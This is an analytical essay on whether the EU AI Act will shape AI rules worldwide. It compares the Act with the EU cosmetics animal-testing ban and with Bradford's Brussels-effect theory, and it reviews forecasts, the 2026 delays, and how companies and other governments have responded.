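Europe's share of the world cosmetics market appears to have fallen a long way since 2010, when the Commission put it at almost half. L'Oréal's *Beauty market* estimates it at 24% for 2025, behind North America at 28% and North Asia at 27%. The two sources may define the market differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But Cosmetics Europe (2025), the industry's trade association, puts 2024 retail sales at €104 billion in Europe, €107 billion in the United States and €65 billion in China. Europe accounts for 29% of the total when its figures for Japan, Brazil, India and South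 Korea are included, so its share of the world market must be lower.

Few large companies could afford to give up a market of that size, so Bradford's first condition still holds. But they did not want to give up China either, which creates a problem for another part of the theory. Bradford expects the strictest rule to prevail because a product that meets it will usually meet the other rules too. The EU and Chinese rules on animal testing could not be ranked this way, because the EU wanted safety files without animal data and China would not accept such files for many products.

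Bradford considers cases where two countries are each stricter on a different point, and suggests that companies unable to separate the markets may follow both rules. Bradford expects this to raise the global standard. But a cosmetics company could follow both rules by keeping separate safety files, and the animal tests continued.

Non-divisibility is therefore the weakest part of the case. Bradford thinks a Brussels effect is unlikely where companies can adapt to different rules cheaply. If a product sells well in China, even an expensive animal test may cost little compared with the sales it allows.

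Where regulators leave the choice of evidence to companies, the European approach can be cheaper. The Commission gave the example of a laboratory method that partly replaces the animal test for cancer. It cost €12,000 to €35,000 per substance and took two to seven weeks, while the animal test cost €1 million to €1.5 million and took three years. Validation of new methods also sped up, from six between 1998 and 2002 to 13 between 2003 and 2009. The companies, campaigners and officials the Commission consulted generally credited the ban with speeding up the research. A company that has paid for such evidence to sell in Europe has good reason to use it anywhere that will accept it, which gives the ban a de facto effect outside Europe.

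Bradford's theory gives two reasons to expect the EU to rely on diplomacy to spread this ban. First, market pressure works best on countries that sell a lot to Europe, but the EU exports much more in cosmetics than it imports. Its exports were worth €12.4 billion in 2010, and Cosmetics Europe's *Our Industry* puts European exports at €29.8 billion in 2025. Second, markets seldom spread a rule far enough when the EU's aim is moral, because a company can obey the rule in Europe and continue the objectionable practice elsewhere. The Commission's 2013 promise to promote alternative methods through trade talks is consistent with this theory.

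## Predicting whether the EU AI Act will spread

Researchers who forecast the reach of the EU's AI Act seldom use the cosmetics ban as a precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung apply Bradford's theory to AI in detail but do not discuss the ban. Their three case studies are data protection, product liability and the safety rules behind the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that toys, machinery and many other goods meet EU law. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, took his main comparison from data protection in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) starts from product safety. Bradford's book on technology, *Digital Empires* (2023), deals mainly with data, competition and online content. The ban enters this debate only indirectly, as one of the many examples behind Bradford's theory.

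The precedents that Siegmann and Anderljung do use have a mixed record. After the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018, one count found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. But WhatsApp introduced some of the most criticised parts of its 2021 privacy update only outside Europe. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, yet in 2001 the Commission could identify barely a hundred court decisions under it in Europe, so the law may have changed little in practice. The CE rules spread widely. They are the closest match because the AI Act uses the same system for high-risk AI.

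### What the Act regulates

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices and AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps the police. Before selling such a system in the EU, a company must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. In most cases the company checks its own compliance. Other rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake, but most AI systems face no new duties.

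The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Developers of these models must disclose certain information, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess that risk. Engler, and Siegmann and Anderljung, made their forecasts in 2022, before the chapter's text was final.

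### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung explain the de facto Brussels effect through two decisions companies make. When the EU adopts a stricter rule, a company decides whether its European sales still justify staying in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere too or keep a separate version for other countries. In practice, it weighs both decisions together.

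The second decision depends on profits outside the EU. The company sells one version everywhere if:

*profit from the compliant version ≥ profit from a separate version − cost of maintaining the separate version*

The initial cost of meeting the EU rule doesn't affect a company's choice between selling the compliant version abroad and making a separate one, because the company has already paid that cost to stay in Europe. The compliant version may earn less abroad if customers there like it less, or if each new customer adds to the cost of compliance. But a separate version adds costs, such as a second development process, a second set of documents and a way to tell which customers are in the EU.

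Suppose a company could earn €92 million outside the EU by selling the compliant version of its hiring software, or €98 million, minus maintenance costs, by selling a separate version. If maintaining the separate version costs less than €6 million, the company earns more by selling it and follows the EU rule only in the EU. If maintenance costs more than that, say €10 million, the separate version brings in only €88 million, and the company sells the compliant one everywhere.

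Whether the cost is closer to 10 or to 2 depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A company may have to train a second model from scratch if a rule requires new training data, but a second version costs almost nothing if the rule requires only a notice on the screen. Tesla, for example, responded to European rules on driver assistance with a software update that limited its Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

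In the model, a product that complies with EU law also complies with every other country's law. China's rules on animal testing made this assumption false for cosmetics, and its AI rules could make it false for AI. In 2022 China proposed to forbid AI-generated content that endangered social stability, and a chatbot could break that rule while meeting every EU rule. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that incompatible laws would weaken the Brussels effect. China's laws could also weaken it in other countries, because a company that has to build a second version for China has already paid much of the €10 million and may find it cheap to sell that version elsewhere.

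They also leave aside most differences in the cost of proving compliance, although separate safety files let cosmetics companies serve both Europe and China. Much of the AI Act also concerns tests and documents, which a company could prepare for Europe alone. But if a test uncovers a fault in a company's European system, an American court might expect the company to know that the same fault exists in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung think this could push companies to fix such faults everywhere, though they add that some might separate their products to avoid the liability.

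### Which rules they expected to spread

The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk, and estimated that compliance would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing them. A study for the Commission put the figure as high as 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that the rules would spread for AI in products that already needed safety checks, above all medical devices. Manufacturers tend to design one device that satisfies both European and American rules, and changing it can mean repeating expensive studies.

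The paper is less confident that the EU's rules will spread for software that manages workers. Companies might adopt the rules everywhere to avoid bad publicity like Amazon's when its CV-screening tool was found to favour men. But the signs of a good employee may differ between countries, in which case companies would have a reason to train separate systems anyway. The paper predicts little effect on credit scoring, which national companies mostly provide, or on police and border systems, which governments prefer to buy at home.

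The forecast also varied by requirement. A company that has documented its system for Europe can give the same documents to customers elsewhere at little cost, whereas human oversight may need more staff as sales grow. The rules on training data could either help or hinder the Act's spread. They would often require early forking, but the proposal also asked for data suited to the place where the system would operate. A company that had to train on European data for Europe would already have a separate version.

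For foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products, Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU rules would likely spread in some cases. Much would depend on whether developers had to change the original training to comply. If they could comply by adjusting a finished model or filtering its answers, they could do so for Europe alone. They could also forbid customers to use the model for high-risk purposes, as OpenAI already did when it barred them from using GPT-3 to decide who should get credit or a job.

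They expected the duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes to have only a weak effect, unless customers came to see disclosure as a sign of a trustworthy company. Most of the bans seemed unlikely to spread through companies, since a company that withdraws a product from Europe has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. The possible exception was the ban on subliminal manipulation, which was worded so vaguely that social media companies might redesign their recommendation systems as a precaution and then use the new design everywhere.

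Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's most important influence might be on other governments, which could borrow its requirements for high-risk systems while deciding for themselves which systems were high-risk. They considered this more likely in China than at the federal level in the United States, where they expected any influence to come through states such as California. They found little evidence that corporate lobbying leads other countries to adopt EU-style laws, as Bradford proposes, and their one clear example from the EU was an environmental management scheme. They warned that a similar law abroad does not by itself prove EU influence.

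### The case for a limited effect

Engler expected less influence, partly because he defined the Brussels effect more narrowly. He counted only rules that the EU sets alone and spreads through the attraction of its market. Siegmann and Anderljung also counted diplomacy and voluntary copying.

The two forecasts were similar on regulated products. Engler thought manufacturers would follow the Act worldwide because one production line costs less than two. But he doubted that the EU would write the detailed rules by itself. The Act leaves technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments would try to influence the result.

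Engler was more sceptical about software, which companies can vary more easily than mass-produced goods. In the Brookings paper, he contrasted LinkedIn with a contractor that builds hiring systems for individual employers. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users in many countries, so a change made for Europe would probably affect everyone. The contractor already builds different models for different jobs and languages, and could apply the EU's more expensive requirements only to the European ones.

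Siegmann and Anderljung accepted the point about LinkedIn where the Act requires deep changes to the system, but noted that a platform could add human oversight or filter results for European users alone. They were more sceptical about chatbots than Engler, who expected websites everywhere to disclose their chatbots because adding a notice is trivial. They replied that a website can just as easily identify European visitors by their internet address and show the notice only to them. In terms of their model, Engler emphasised the low cost of complying, while they emphasised the low cost of keeping a second version. Both costs are so small that reputation or habit could decide whether companies show the notice worldwide.

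### When a rule spreads without its purpose

Almada and Radu think the Act will probably spread, and that this could be harmful. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. That law measures risk by multiplying a harm's probability by its severity, which works reasonably well for a machine that might injure its operator, but less well for harm to a person's dignity or for many small intrusions that become serious only in combination.

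Almada and Radu also object to who interprets the rules. The Act describes its requirements in abstract terms, and companies must turn them into software. Private standards bodies offer guidance, but they discuss it in technical language and seldom involve the public. A country that copies the Act could therefore copy a weak way of protecting rights. Almada and Radu feared that the EU was making this worse by pushing for a similar approach in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which could otherwise have made up for the Act's weaknesses.

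Weak protection may still be better than none, particularly in countries that had no AI rules before. Governments can also copy the Act selectively, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected, and add stronger rights of their own. The final Act also goes somewhat beyond product safety by requiring public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But the problem that Almada and Radu identify remains. A government could adopt the Act's paperwork requirements, and companies could meet them, without people gaining much protection.

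### The delayed timetable

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules but kept the duty to disclose AI interactions. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

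| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

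The amendments reduced duties for smaller organisations but also added restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, as Philip Haynes describes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and criticises the EU for only giving itself more time.

Because of the delay, the most confident prediction will be the last that anyone can test. Medical device companies may already be preparing, but the rules for their products do not apply until 2028. The evidence so far comes mainly from general-purpose models, and the 2022 forecasts were more tentative about those.

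### How AI companies have responded

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

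Signing the code shows only that a company intends to comply in Europe. The safety chapter could still have effects elsewhere, because developers who follow it assess the most serious risks of a model as a whole. A company that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has little reason to repeat the test for each country. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies for managing such risks before the Act became law, so the code may have made their practices more consistent without having prompted them.

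Other companies have treated Europe separately by launching products there late or withholding them. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones in 2024 and released it there the following spring. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU until March 2025. It also did not license some of its image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the EU.

These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because the companies mostly blamed other laws. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, and Ireland's data protection regulator objected to Meta's assistant. But the cases do show how easily a company that distributes software online can treat Europe as a separate market. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that developers might launch elsewhere first and pay for EU compliance later. Delaying a European launch lets a company earn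 money from the less restricted version while it decides whether a European one is worth the cost.

### What other governments have done

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is one of the closest to the EU's. It places extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requires companies to label AI-generated content. But it has no list of banned uses comparable to the EU's, and its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that also grades AI systems by risk. Siegmann and Anderljung reported in 2022 that a Brazilian legislator had named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for an earlier proposal, so European influence is easier to establish in Brazil than in most countries.

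Other governments have chosen lighter rules or none. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI development and imposes no penalties on companies. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. These requirements resemble the safety chapter of the EU's code, but they also resemble what several developers, most of them based in California, were already doing, so the similarity is weak evidence of EU influence.

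This pattern fits the expectation that governments would borrow parts of the Act but not its overall structure. It gives less support to the hope that the Act would become a world standard. The European Commission still says on its *AI Act* page that the law positions Europe "to play a leading role globally".

### American opposition and Bradford's response

Siegmann and Anderljung expected weaker regulation in the United States, but their model of a company's choice does not include a foreign government punishing the EU for its rules. Vice President JD Vance warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he criticised European rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules discriminated against such companies. In December he signed an executive order against state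 AI laws, which could hinder the spread of EU-style rules through California, the route Siegmann and Anderljung had thought most promising.

It is hard to say how much this pressure contributed to the EU's postponement, because dozens of European companies had also asked for a delay and the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. But American opposition changes the incentives in Bradford's theory. An American developer that dislikes an EU rule can now ask Washington to fight it, instead of asking Washington to impose it on rivals at home.

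Bradford has continued to defend strict rules. In *Digital Empires* she argued that Europe's rights-based approach was gaining support among democracies as the American free-market approach lost its appeal. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she rejected the claim that rules such as the AI Act explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. She instead blamed the fragmented single market, a shortage of investment capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. In a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientists R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone, she opposed the EU's turn towards deregulation.

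If Bradford is right about the causes of Europe's weakness in technology, loosening the Act will reduce the EU's influence and bring little growth. But her theory also depends on European politicians continuing to want strict rules. The Commission kept to its 2013 deadline for the cosmetics ban, but in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.
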